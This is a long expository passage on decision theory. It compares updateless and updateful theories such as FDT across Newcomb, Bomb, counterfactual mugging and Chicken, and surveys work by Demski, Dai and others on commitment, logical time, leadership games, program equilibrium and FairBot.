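An evidential theory conditions on the action or policy without intervening. A functional theory intervenes, but in a diagram that also includes logical dependence, so changing the agent's policy changes the policy of anyone who runs the same code. Combining these three kinds of dependence with the choice of whether to update gives six theories. MacDermott and colleagues compare them on three problems. Two of these are a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with the same code and a version of Newcomb's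 problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box after seeing that it is full.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidential, updateful** | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| **Causal, updateful** | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| **Functional, updateful** | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
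| **Evidential, updateless** | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Causal, updateless** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **Functional, updateless (FDT)** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, the three updateful theories recommend taking both boxes, and the three updateless ones recommend taking one. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take both boxes average $11,000, while those who take one box when they see the million average $990,010. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an updateless causal agent still defects, because in an ordinary causal diagram her policy does not affect her twin's.

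Bomb works like the problem with transparent boxes. An updateless causal decision theorist would take Left, because her policy determines what the simulation does, while an updateful functional decision theorist would take Right. The objection from Bomb therefore applies to refusing to update, whatever account of dependence the theory uses. MacDermott and colleagues also note that an agent who compares whole policies but still conditions on her observation will almost always act like an ordinary updateful agent. The conflict thus comes from judging policies by the prior rather than from choosing a policy in itself.

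Some of MacAskill's other objections concern dependence. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, without running anything like the agent's algorithm. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, although the case for taking one did not seem to depend on how the predictor works. He also imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign's meaning is also reversed in that country, and different algorithms if it isn't. MacAskill thought there was no further fact about which interpretation is correct, and so none about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm.

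Demski sympathized with the worry about weak predictors and treated it as a requirement for a better account of dependence. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would discover the logical dependences it needs. They suggest the updateless evidential theory as a probable substitute, since it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. The substitute would avoid much of the trouble about algorithms, but an agent following it would still take Left in Bomb.

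In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes "personal decision theory" (PDT), which has each agent choose the act that would bring that particular agent the highest utility. Causal decision theory, as he defines it, instead uses the average utility for a population. He ranks theories by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made everyone follow them, which is close to Schwarz's engineer's question. PDT is optimal by this measure if agents' beliefs are correct and a person's decision theory affects her utility only through her act.

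The second condition fails when a predictor responds to the agent's decision theory, as in the cases that UDT's supporters and critics dispute. In Newcomb's problem, PDT recommends taking both boxes. Sjölander calculates that, with a sufficiently accurate predictor, evidential theory does better than causal theory if switching everyone to causal theory would raise the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that is a tenth of a percentage point.

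### A theory of commitment

MacAskill thought that FDT and its rivals were answers to different questions. Causal and evidential decision theory each give a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argued that agents who follow FDT end up with more utility, which is a claim about the best decision procedure. The criterion and the best procedure can differ. In chess, for example, the criterion of success is checkmate, but a player wins by following rules such as not bringing the queen out early.

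MacAskill instead proposed applying causal decision theory separately to everything, including acts, dispositions and rules. On this view, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the right act, but being someone who cooperates may be the right disposition, because other people can often tell what sort of person they are dealing with.

In July 2026 a writer on LessWrong proposed that the site's decision theorists should describe their work as being about commitment. Everyone agrees that the hitchhiker should, if she can, commit to paying. The writer suggested making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A person who kept it would act as FDT recommends, without having to believe that she can change the past or that burning to death is rational. In Bomb, she would want to take Right but feel bound to take Left. The writer acknowledged that whether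 people can keep such a commitment when it means burning to death is a psychological question.

The proposal removes much of the disagreement. If an agent can bind herself simply by deciding to, then choosing a policy is an earlier decision that causal decision theory can recommend for its effects. But that choice affects only later predictions, such as the one based on Omega's scan in counterfactual mugging. If the predictor in Bomb simulated the agent before she committed herself, a causal decision theorist has no reason to include that case in her policy, while an updateless agent includes it anyway. The writer thought this difference hardly matters for people, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail.

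The writer also argued that MacAskill's version fails in counterfactual mugging with a digit of π. An agent who has never thought about such a case may have no disposition that covers it, and once she knows the digit, she has no causal reason to form one. A general commitment would cover cases she had not foreseen, as long as she can work out what she would have committed to.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing in 2021, thought that little of substance was left to dispute in cases like the hitchhiker's. Both sides agree that it is better to be a person who pays, and that the hitchhiker should commit herself to paying if she can. They disagree about whether to call the payment rational or an irrational act that follows from a rational disposition. Carlsmith did not think the label mattered much, though he acknowledged that a person may still feel torn when the time comes. Someone who threatened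 to destroy the world to deter an invasion, and whose threat has failed, still has to decide whether to press the button, whatever the act is called.

### Which state of knowledge should judge a policy?

Carlsmith was willing to give up Guaranteed Payoffs, but he worried about what should replace it. An agent who follows the policy she would have chosen earlier has to know how much earlier. In Bomb, the earlier state is one in which she knows how the predictor works but not what the prediction was. Outside such stories, an agent may never have been in a state like this. She might learn about Omega's offer and the result of the coin toss at the same time. She then has to follow the policy that is best given a state of knowledge nobody has ever held, and she has to decide what that state includes.

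Going back to her own past beliefs may not help. As a child she may have belonged to a religion she has since rejected, and she would not want to follow the plans she would have made then. If she imagines the child with an adult's knowledge, she must still decide which parts of that knowledge to remove. Carlsmith imagined going back further, to a soul that does not yet know which world it will be born into. The soul might tell the hitchhiker to pay, or to refuse the lift to discourage her younger self from reckless trips into the desert. If it were uncertain even about logic, it might give weight to gods whose existence is logically impossible.

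In a variation on counterfactual mugging, the best policy depends on which of the agent's earlier states of knowledge is used to judge it. Suppose the agent once thought she was equally likely to meet Omega or a rival predictor. The rival never asks for money. It tosses a coin and, on tails, pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega's request. She has now met Omega, the coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for $100. Given what she knew after learning which predictor existed but before the toss, she should pay, because paying is worth an average of $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing. Given what she knew before learning which predictor existed, she should refuse, because refusing is worth an average of $2,500 and paying is worth $2,475. Dai's theory uses whatever prior the agent's code contains. This settles the matter for a machine whose designer has chosen a prior, but a person still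 has to decide which state of knowledge to use.

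## 2019: an agent that sets its policy before others form theirs

How much an agent knows when it judges its policies also matters in games. An agent that knows less treats fewer facts as fixed, and the facts it leaves open may include what the other players will do. It can then consider how their behaviour would change with each policy it might adopt. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) describes an agent that tries to do this in every game it plays. Demski still regarded UDT as the ideal against which to measure other decision theories, but he had begun to think it was wrong in spirit as well as in detail, because it helped him so little in thinking about several agents at once.

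### What an updateless agent is after

Under the heading "What UDT Wants", Demski described such an agent as always competing to be the "most meta". It does not want to look at any information until it has worked out the best way to use it. Alice follows this principle in the earlier card game when she decides how to treat a low card before looking at her card, because her rule affects what Bob infers from a hidden card.

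The agent also searches for policies instead of making decisions directly. A policy covers situations that may never arise, and what it specifies for those situations can influence the other players. In Schelling's example, Ben went right because of what Ann would have done if he had gone left.

Demski then wrote that the agent wants to move first in every game, but he immediately corrected this to wanting the option of moving first. He argued that deciding earlier is always better if one of the agent's options is to decide later.

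Standard game theory assumes that a player somehow knows everyone else's policy and has to respond to it. Demski's agent wants to understand how the others form their policies and to influence that process as much as possible to its own benefit. It would like to announce binding commitments before anyone else can, so that the others have to react to them. Ideally, it would also know the other agents in detail, including how their behaviour depends on its own.

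These aims conflict even when only one player has them. An agent has to compute to study the other players, and in doing so it may learn what they are going to do, like the agent that foresaw a demand for nine dollars and settled for one. A policy is also harder to choose than an action, yet an agent that wants others to take account of its policy has to choose it quickly and make it simple enough for them to predict. Demski offered this picture as one intuition about what UDT is meant to be, and acknowledged that another might be more useful.

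### Logical time

Moving first, in this picture, has little to do with when a player acts. The two players who divide ten dollars may write down their numbers at the same moment, but the agent's number depends on the human's. Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) had introduced the term "logical time" for an ordering of decisions based on which reasoning takes account of which other reasoning. For example, a chess player might consider moving her bishop, play out the game in her head, lose after several moves and leave the bishop where it is. Her real move depends on the imagined game, so it comes later in logical time.

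Someone who predicts a decision places himself after it in logical time. Two people who try to predict each other therefore compete to be later. Trying to be later can be a mistake in Chicken, because a driver who foresees that the other will go straight has to swerve. In a Nash equilibrium, each driver best-responds to the other, which puts each of them after the other, so logical time runs in a loop.

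Demski made the idea more concrete by imagining a theorem prover that works through proofs in order of length, where the logical time of a fact is the point at which the prover reaches it. If a predictor reasons from stronger axioms than the agent does, it may have a short proof of what the agent will do. The agent sees only that the prediction comes early in the order and concludes that it cannot influence the prediction, though it would do better to act as if it could. With a logical inductor, the market of traders that Demski used for policy selection, early predictions can be very reliable but never certain. The agent, which comes later, then always adds a little information, so the loop is no longer strict.

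Agents learn to predict each other from similar cases, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. Demski concluded that in logical time every game is iterated, meaning that the players repeat it. Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, an agent can play tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) by treating simpler versions of the game as the earlier rounds. The agent can also shape other players' policies this way. If Ben goes straight in every simpler version of Chicken that Ann examines, she learns to swerve. But the folk theorem implies that repetition can make almost any outcome an equilibrium, including very bad ones, which worsens the problem of equilibrium selection.

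In the 2019 post, Demski applied the same idea to FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which can be proved with Löb's theorem. Working out their behaviour step by step looks like playing a repeated game in which "provable" means "true in every round so far". FairBot then corresponds to Grim Trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and never cooperates again.

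Each FairBot cooperates because the other does, which is another loop. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), Garrabrant hoped to remove such loops by separating abstract descriptions of a thing from detailed ones. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he and Demski worked.) In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the agent's action would come before the predictor fills the boxes, and the physical action would come after. For the FairBots, an abstract proof of cooperation would come before either program runs.

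Garrabrant needed a causal arrow from a rough description to a detailed one. Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect, the best available, does not handle this well, because one can calculate the rough description from the detailed one, so the natural arrow runs the other way. Demski had advised readers not to take logical time too seriously and had no interest in defining it formally. The term is useful for describing which agent takes account of which, but it does not determine the order when two agents disagree about it.

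### Choosing a response function

Suppose Ben is updateless and will see what Ann does before he acts. Ann will find out his response function and then choose the action that is best for her. Standard game theory takes her action as given and asks for Ben's best response. Demski's agent asks which response function would lead her to act in the way that suits Ben best. In this table, yielding means swerving in Chicken and cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while standing firm means going straight or defecting:

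| Ben's response function | Ann in Chicken | Ben gets | Ann in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always yield** | Goes straight | 1 | Defects | 0 |
| **Always stand firm** | Swerves | 4 | Defects | 2 |
| **Match her** | Swerves | 3 | Cooperates | 3 |
| **Do the opposite** | Goes straight | 1 | Defects | 0 |

Whether an updateless agent exploits the other player or cooperates depends on the payoffs. In Chicken, an updateful Ben would do the opposite of whatever Ann did and get 1, as backward induction predicts, while an updateless Ben goes straight whatever she does and gets 4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the updateless Ben matches Ann's move.

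The agent is not an especially generous partner. Suppose Ben always defects if Ann defects, but cooperates only with probability a if she cooperates. Ann then expects 3a from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so she cooperates if a is above 2/3. When she does, Ben expects 3a + 4(1 − a), or 4 − a, so he does best by setting a just above 2/3. He then gets almost 3⅓, while Ann gets barely more than the 2 she would get if both defected.

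Demski used this kind of reasoning to criticise Nash equilibrium. If one player always best-responds, the other should choose a response function based on what that function leads the first player to do, and the best function may not be to best-respond. He added that if both players choose this way, the original problem recurs one level higher, as in Howard's metagames.

Ben's advantage depends on whether Ann can learn or predict his policy, adapts to it, and trusts him to keep it. Suppose his policy is always to go straight, and Ann has probability r of finding this out and swerving. Otherwise she goes straight too. The policy is then worth 4r to Ben, and swerving is worth 1, so the policy is better only if r is above 1/4. Suppose instead that Ann knows the policy but thinks Ben will keep it only with probability h if she goes straight. Going straight is worth 4(1 − h) to her and swerving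 is worth 1, so she swerves only if h is above 3/4. Demski took the first requirement, that Ann can learn or predict the policy, from the usual assumption that players can determine which strategies the others have chosen. On that assumption, updateful players must give in to an updateless bully, and they gain nothing by trying to bully an updateless agent that refuses to give in.

### The cheater and the punisher

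Dai had described a similar advantage in an online discussion in 2009. Ann decides whether to cheat Ben, and Ben then decides whether to punish her at some cost to himself. Dai gave no numbers, but the following payoffs fit his description, with Ann's first:

| | Ben punishes cheating | Ben lets it go |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stays honest** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann cheats** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Once Ann has cheated, an updateful Ben treats the cheating as fixed. Punishing her would give him 0 and letting it go gives him 1, so he lets it go. Ann foresees this and cheats. An updateless Ben judges the policy of punishing by its effect on Ann, who can predict him. If he would punish cheating, Ann stays honest and he gets 2 without punishing her.

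But Dai noticed that Ann could reason in the same way. She could decide to cheat no matter what she predicts about Ben, expecting him to foresee this and conclude that punishing her would be pointless. In the earlier example, the thief's response to Alice's policy was fixed, so she only had to weigh the costs. Here Ben's advantage depends on Ann being willing to adapt, and UDT gives her no more reason to adapt than it gives him.

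Dai described the result as turning a game with successive moves into one with simultaneous moves, which has more equilibria. Another participant pointed out that game theorists make this conversion routinely. In one Nash equilibrium, Ann stays honest and Ben would always punish cheating. In another, she cheats and he lets it go. Ben can even keep her honest by punishing only some of the time. With the payoffs above, a third is enough, since cheating then gives her 3 × 2/3 = 2 on average. Selten's requirement of subgame perfection rules out the equilibria that rely on costly punishment. Dai accepted the correction and restated the difficulty, saying that backward induction no longer seemed reasonable under UDT and that he did not know what could replace it in narrowing down the solutions.

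The discussion also covered what Ben should think if Ann cheats anyway. If he was certain that she would predict his punishment and be deterred by it, then something he considered logically impossible has happened. One answer was that he should never have been certain. If he allows for some chance that she will cheat whatever his policy is, punishing can still be the best policy, but he has to expect to punish her occasionally.

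A classical game theorist would object that players can normally see each other's actions but not each other's thoughts. Suppose a man taps his baseball bat and describes the people he has beaten up for cheating him. His talk doesn't show that he will do it again, because if it worked, men with no intention of using the bat would say the same things. Police reports about his earlier victims would be better evidence, but then he is playing a repeated game, and each beating may benefit him by intimidating the next opponent. Updatelessness makes a difference in a single encounter only if the other player can tell an updateless agent from someone who only claims to be one.

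### How much a leader gains

Economists and mathematicians have studied the value of moving first in games where this difficulty does not arise. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) studied games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees the commitment and always chooses a best reply. They proved that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as her payoffs from the Nash and correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game. An earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), notes that in a generic game, one without special coincidences among the payoffs, the leader has only one equilibrium payoff when she commits first.

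In Chicken, the leader gets 4. A driver gets 4, 2 or 1 in the three Nash equilibria, and 2.5 with the shared coin toss. In the game of cheating and punishing, Ben gets 2 if he leads by committing to punish, and Ann gets 3 if she leads by committing to cheat. Each does as well by leading as in his or her favourite equilibrium, so the important question is which of them leads.

In this result, the leader can commit to mixed strategies, which choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. Ann wins a dollar from Ben if the sides match and pays him a dollar if they don't. Ben would lose every time if he had to announce his side first, but if he can commit to tossing the coin, he breaks even on average, as in simultaneous play. This is another reason to choose a policy rather than an action.

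*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) builds on this work. It shows that, in two-player games without degenerate ties, if a leader's best commitment is to a single action, that action and the follower's best reply form a Nash equilibrium. Ben's victory in Chicken is an example, since his commitment determines which of the game's equilibria the drivers reach. Committing to a response function can lead to an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the original game, as when Ben commits to matching Ann's action in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

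Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. This can happen because, among other reasons, the followers then have to respond to each other as well as to the leader. Suppose Ben commits to opening his shop early, and Ann and Clara each choose between two cafés, caring only about meeting each other. Ben gains if they meet at the café next to his shop, but meeting at either café is an equilibrium for them whatever he does, so his commitment can't determine where they go. An updateless agent that wants to set the equilibrium for everyone would need commitments that change how the others respond to each other. Even with two players, the theorem applies only once the leader has been chosen, whereas Demski's agent has to become the leader through its own reasoning.

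### Deciding early to wait

A leader also has to know whom she is leading. Suppose Ben thinks there is an 80% chance that Ann will adapt to his policy and a 20% chance that she is reckless and will go straight whatever he does. Assume he can find out which she is before he has to steer. His options are worth the following:

| Ben's policy | If Ann adapts (80%) | If Ann is reckless (20%) | Average |
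|---|---|---|---|
| **Always go straight** | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| **Wait, then best-respond** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Swerve only if she is reckless** | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |

The last policy is the best of the three. Ben adopts it early, but it includes using what he learns later. This is why Demski preferred having the option to move first over simply moving first. The policies an agent can choose early include every way of waiting, so the best of them is at least as good as waiting, judged by the agent's own prior.

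The argument requires the other players to react to the policy the agent adopts. If Ann instead reacts to Ben's ability to wait, he might do better without it, like the driver who throws out the steering wheel. The agent's early beliefs must also be good enough for it to recognise when to wait. Demski wrote that these beliefs should at least reflect how poor they are, but logical induction offers essentially no guarantees about beliefs formed after so little thought.

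In a comment on Demski's post, Dai took the preference for higher levels further. He suggested that decision theory as a philosophical subject is one level above what UDT tries to be, and that metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works, is above that. Any decision theory people devise may have a flaw that other agents could exploit, perhaps in how quickly or cleverly it makes commitments. He therefore thought it could be dangerous to put superhuman amounts of computation into anything other than philosophy, at least until philosophical reasoning recommended doing something else. This would be the most general form of waiting, and an agent that did it would need some assurance that nobody could take advantage of it while it thought.

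Another commenter believed that an agent could think longer without giving others such an opening. An updateless driver swerves to avoid a madman. A clever opponent who knows this might turn himself into a madman to make the driver swerve. But the driver's policy then affects the opponent's reasoning as well as the final outcome. The driver could remove clever opponents' reason to go mad by being prepared to crash into madmen who used to be clever.

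Dai replied that this would require logical updatelessness, which nobody knows how to achieve in general. The commenter answered with an explicit rule. For each action a, the program looks for the highest number u for which it can prove "if I do a, my utility is at least u", and it chooses the action with the highest u.

In Chicken, the program can always prove that swerving is worth at least 1. Going straight is worth 4 if the program can prove that its opponent would then swerve, but otherwise guarantees only 0. The program therefore swerves unless it can prove that its opponent would swerve if it went straight. It swerves against a madman, and also against a copy of itself, because it cannot prove that the copy would swerve. It goes straight against a driver whose rule is to swerve if the other driver doesn't.

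Dai then asked how the commenter, as a human with far less computing power, would play against this program. Dai said he would go straight, because the program would simulate him, find that he wouldn't swerve, and swerve itself. The commenter said he would go straight too, if he could assume that the program's axioms were consistent. Otherwise the program might falsely prove that he would swerve, and they would crash.

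Dai's objection seems decisive against this rule, because the program treats its opponent's choice as settled once it has proved what that choice is. The rule was supposed to deter people from becoming madmen, but anyone who understands it can beat the program by refusing to swerve. Dai added that thinking for longer can harm an agent even if nobody exploits it, because the agent may become so hard to predict that it misses a chance to cooperate with others or exploit them.

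### No best player

These exchanges led cousin_it to doubt that multiplayer games have a best player. Which player does best depends on which others exist, and so does the choice of a theory for picking the best player. Another participant gave a simple argument for this. If a game has several Nash equilibria, as Chicken does, and different players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on the opponent. Similarly, in contests between programs that reason by proof, somebody can always write a program that tries to defect against exactly one chosen opponent.

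Demski accepted that no strategy works against everyone, but thought that this was a bad way to think about game theory. The argument relies on Nash equilibria, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that the players know which equilibrium they are in. That assumption is doubtful when there are several. The other participant agreed that the concept was inadequate, and added that a game's payoffs could depend on digits of a number far beyond anyone's ability to compute, yet an analysis of its equilibria would still treat those digits as known.

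Demski compared this with decisions that involve only one agent. There, too, no policy is best in every possible environment, but one policy is best given the agent's uncertainty about its environment, which he found a fairly satisfying answer. He wanted game theory to work the same way, as an application of decision theory that needs no special rules for reasoning about other agents. UDT had not achieved this, although he still thought better coordination should be possible.

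One reply was that game theory needs no such rules because it applies however players reason, and even when they do not reason at all, as with the three mating strategies of the side-blotched lizard. On this view, game theory limits what any decision theory can achieve, since no player can reason their way out of a bad equilibrium alone. That is a fair description of players already in an equilibrium. But Demski's agent is trying to affect which equilibrium they reach, and predicting whether it will succeed requires an account of how players form their policies.

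The agent's prior is also a problem. Another reader argued that UDT 1.1 is not well defined when the environment has to be larger than the agent, as when the environment contains a full simulation of the agent. Two players cannot each hold a complete model of the other inside a part of themselves. An agent that wants to know in detail how everyone else's behaviour depends on its own therefore has to use simplified models of the others, and its commitments can be no better than those models.

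## 2019 to 2022: what happens when both agents want to commit first

Ben wins at Chicken in the earlier examples because Ann adapts to his policy. If Ann is updateless too, she tries to set her policy before he forms his, and neither adapts to the other. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski concluded that two such agents would coordinate badly.

### Choosing without looking

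An updateless agent decides first in logical time when it plays against an adapting agent, but two updateless agents decide at the same time. Demski compared this to making both players write their decisions on slips of paper without peeking, which is a poor way to coordinate. Agents with other decision theories also face simultaneous choices, but they can use experience to guess what the other player will do. An updateless agent chooses its policy without using experience, so it is less able to tell which equilibrium it is in.

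When Ben thought that Ann would probably adapt, his best policy was to go straight unless he found that she was reckless, meaning that she would go straight whatever he did. If Ann has adopted the same policy, neither of them is reckless in this sense, because each would swerve for a reckless driver. Each finds that the other isn't reckless, so both go straight and crash. The policy was worth 3.4 by Ben's prior, but that prior covered only drivers who adapt and drivers who never do, and left out drivers who follow the same policy as Ben.

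Each agent also has more options to compare than if it were choosing an action, and less time to compare them. Demski called the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

Researchers had hoped that two UDT agents would instead recognise each other and find a cooperative outcome, which they called a handshake. This could happen either because each agent could reward the other's cooperation or because each would treat its own cooperation as evidence about the other's. Demski thought that the existing models of a handshake covered only special cases or made unrealistic assumptions.

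### Why finding an equilibrium seems to require learning

In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they repeat the game, in reality or in imagination, and learn from it. In a simple version for Chicken, each driver counts how often the other has swerved and best-responds to that frequency, going straight if it is above one half. If Ann starts by expecting Ben to go straight while he expects her to swerve, every round confirms both expectations, and they settle on the equilibrium that favours him. If they start with identical expectations, they always make the same move. They go straight together until each expects the other to go straight, then swerve together until each expects the other to swerve, and they crash in about half the rounds.

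In this version, the drivers coordinate only if their expectations differ in the right way, and those expectations come from experience. An agent that sets all experience aside before choosing a policy cannot use such differences to decide who should swerve. Demski agreed that theorists can get agents into an equilibrium without learning, but the set-ups he had seen looked artificial to him. He added that the agents might learn only through further computation, so they could still be updateless about what they observe.

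Repeating a game so that players can learn it also changes the game. Yoav Shoham and colleagues had pointed out that it is odd to repeat a game to learn how to play it once, because the players can exploit the repetition. A driver who keeps going straight may crash a few times, but she teaches the other driver to swerve. When a reader suggested letting players learn from earlier rounds without letting their strategies depend on them, Demski replied that the players themselves would still depend on those rounds. A learning method that checked whether going straight taught the other player to swerve would therefore do better than one that didn't. Repeating the whole repeated game doesn't help either, because the result is a longer repeated game.

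Some agents based on logical induction consider only the payoff from their current decision. They roughly converge on correlated equilibria, the kind that a shared coin toss can produce. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

### The folk theorem

Players who do take advantage of repetition can cooperate. Suppose that after each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma there is a 90% chance of another, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. Ann and Ben each choose between always defecting and Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player first defects. Their expected totals are as follows:

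| | Ben plays Grim Trigger | Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Grim Trigger** | 30, 30 | 18, 22 |
| **Ann always defects** | 22, 18 | 20, 20 |

If both play Grim Trigger, a player who switches to always defecting gets 22 instead of 30. If both always defect, a player who switches to Grim Trigger gets 18 instead of 20. Neither player gains by switching in either case, so both are equilibria. Demski compared this change to turning the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Cooperation is already stable in such a game, so the players' remaining problem is to avoid ending up in the equilibrium where both defect.

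There are also many equilibria between these two. The folk theorem is, roughly, that sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit him to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always defects gets at least 2, so the players can sustain any feasible pair of averages above 2. For example, Ben might cooperate in every round while Ann cooperates in only seven rounds out of ten. Ann then averages 3.3 and Ben 2.1. If Ben ever defects, Ann defects for the rest of the game and his average falls towards 2, so he keeps cooperating. The arrangement is equally stable with the roles reversed.

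The theorem doesn't determine which of these equilibria rational players will reach. Researchers had found the bad ones hard to avoid with the decision algorithms they knew how to write down. An updateless agent can't easily rely on experience to choose between equilibria, and if it tries to impose the one it prefers, the other agent can try to do the same.

### Two agents with different priors

UDT 1.1 coordinates well with itself. In the problem where two copies had to pick different options, each worked out the best policy from the same prior, and both arrived at the same policy. Demski compared this to moral theories in which people choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will turn out to be. Unlike copies of one agent, two different agents have no reason to expect that they are choosing from behind the same veil.

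Suppose Ann and Ben are about to learn which of them will be rich. The rich one can pay $1 to give the other $3. If both have a policy of giving, and Ann thinks she will be the rich one with probability p, she expects to gain 3(1 − p) − p, or 3 − 4p dollars, which is positive if p is below 3/4. If each has a prior of 50% on being the rich one, each expects to gain $1. But if each has a prior of 80%, each expects to lose 20 cents, so neither adopts the policy.

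Even if both priors are 50%, Ann gains by giving only if Ben would give in her place, which depends on his prior. She can't learn his prior while she remains behind her own veil.

People can often assume that they share a prior because they have long lived in much the same world and learned a lot about it. Demski objected that a veil of ignorance removes this learning, and so removes the reason to expect the other agent's veil to match. He thought that agents might do better to learn how to construct their veils, though he wasn't sure that this would help them coordinate. He still favoured being updateless about ordinary observations but no longer about logic, and he disliked the distinction because he suspected there was no clean line between them.

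### Programs that read each other

Agents that can't assume a common prior might still coordinate if they could inspect each other. Howard's metagames let players respond to each other's rules but didn't explain how players could see those rules. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, supplied a mechanism in which each player submits a program to a computer that runs all the programs together. Each program can also read the others as files. As *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* observes, this creates a new relationship between the players' decisions, which are neither simultaneous nor sequential because each program can take account of the other.

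Suppose Ann and Ben play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Ann submits a different program, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 2. The same is true for Ben. Neither player can do better by switching programs, so the two programs form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs.

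Tennenholtz proved a general result that he likened to the folk theorems. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach with some combination of mixed strategies, provided each gets at least what the others could hold him to. The players all submit the same program, which contains the agreed strategies and a punishment for anyone who submits a different one. Ann and Ben could submit a program that has Ben always cooperate and Ann cooperate with probability 0.7, which again gives the lopsided payoffs of 3.3 for Ann and 2.1 for Ben. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that two programs that ignore their input and defect are still in equilibrium, so the players still have to select cooperation even though reading code makes it possible.

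Comparing files is also a fragile way to recognise a partner. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program that does this will defect against a version of itself that differs only in a comment, which has no effect on what the program does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof as very brittle for this kind of reason. If two groups of programmers both wanted to cooperate but hadn't agreed on the exact text, their programs would defect against each other.

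### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A better program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It could run that code, but if the opponent did the same, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that search for proofs instead. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if a standard formal system for arithmetic can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. If the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

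It is less obvious why two FairBots cooperate when they meet. Each needs a proof about the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, which kept Demski's agent off the bridge in Troll Bridge, settles the matter here in favour of cooperation. Let C be the statement "both FairBots cooperate":

1. Suppose the formal system contains a proof of C.
2. Each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so each will cooperate, and C is true.
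3. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if C is provable, then C is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves C.
5. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

There is no corresponding proof of mutual defection, because finding a proof makes FairBot cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev, who devised the bargaining game in which a human demands nine dollars, first proved the result. The two programs can be written in different languages and even use different formal systems, so FairBot avoids the fragility of comparing files.

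A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a version by Andrew Critch that checks only proofs up to length k. Two copies cooperate if k is large enough, but how large k has to be is still an open problem.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, using a somewhat stronger formal system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates. They also looked for a program that would be best in some general sense, and found obstacles to several natural ways of defining one.

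### FairBot as Grim Trigger

Demski did not think FairBot showed that agents could coordinate without learning, because of its resemblance to Grim Trigger. If "provable" means "true in every round so far", nothing has been false before the first round, so FairBot starts by cooperating:

| Round | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Both cooperate | FairBot cooperates, the other defects |
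| **2** | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| **3 and later** | Both cooperate | Both defect |

The programs actually do whatever the rounds settle on. On Demski's reading, a proof serves as a prediction, and a program that searches for proofs runs a simple learning process on imaginary rounds. He admitted that this comparison was an intuition, not a proof that all strategic reasoning requires learning.

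Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a similar correspondence without using proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. If the probability is 5%, two such programs simulate each other for about 20 levels on average before one cooperates outright. The programs above it then copy it. The program resembles tit-for-tat, with each level of simulation serving as the previous round. Oesterheld generalised this into a way to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs that play the game once.

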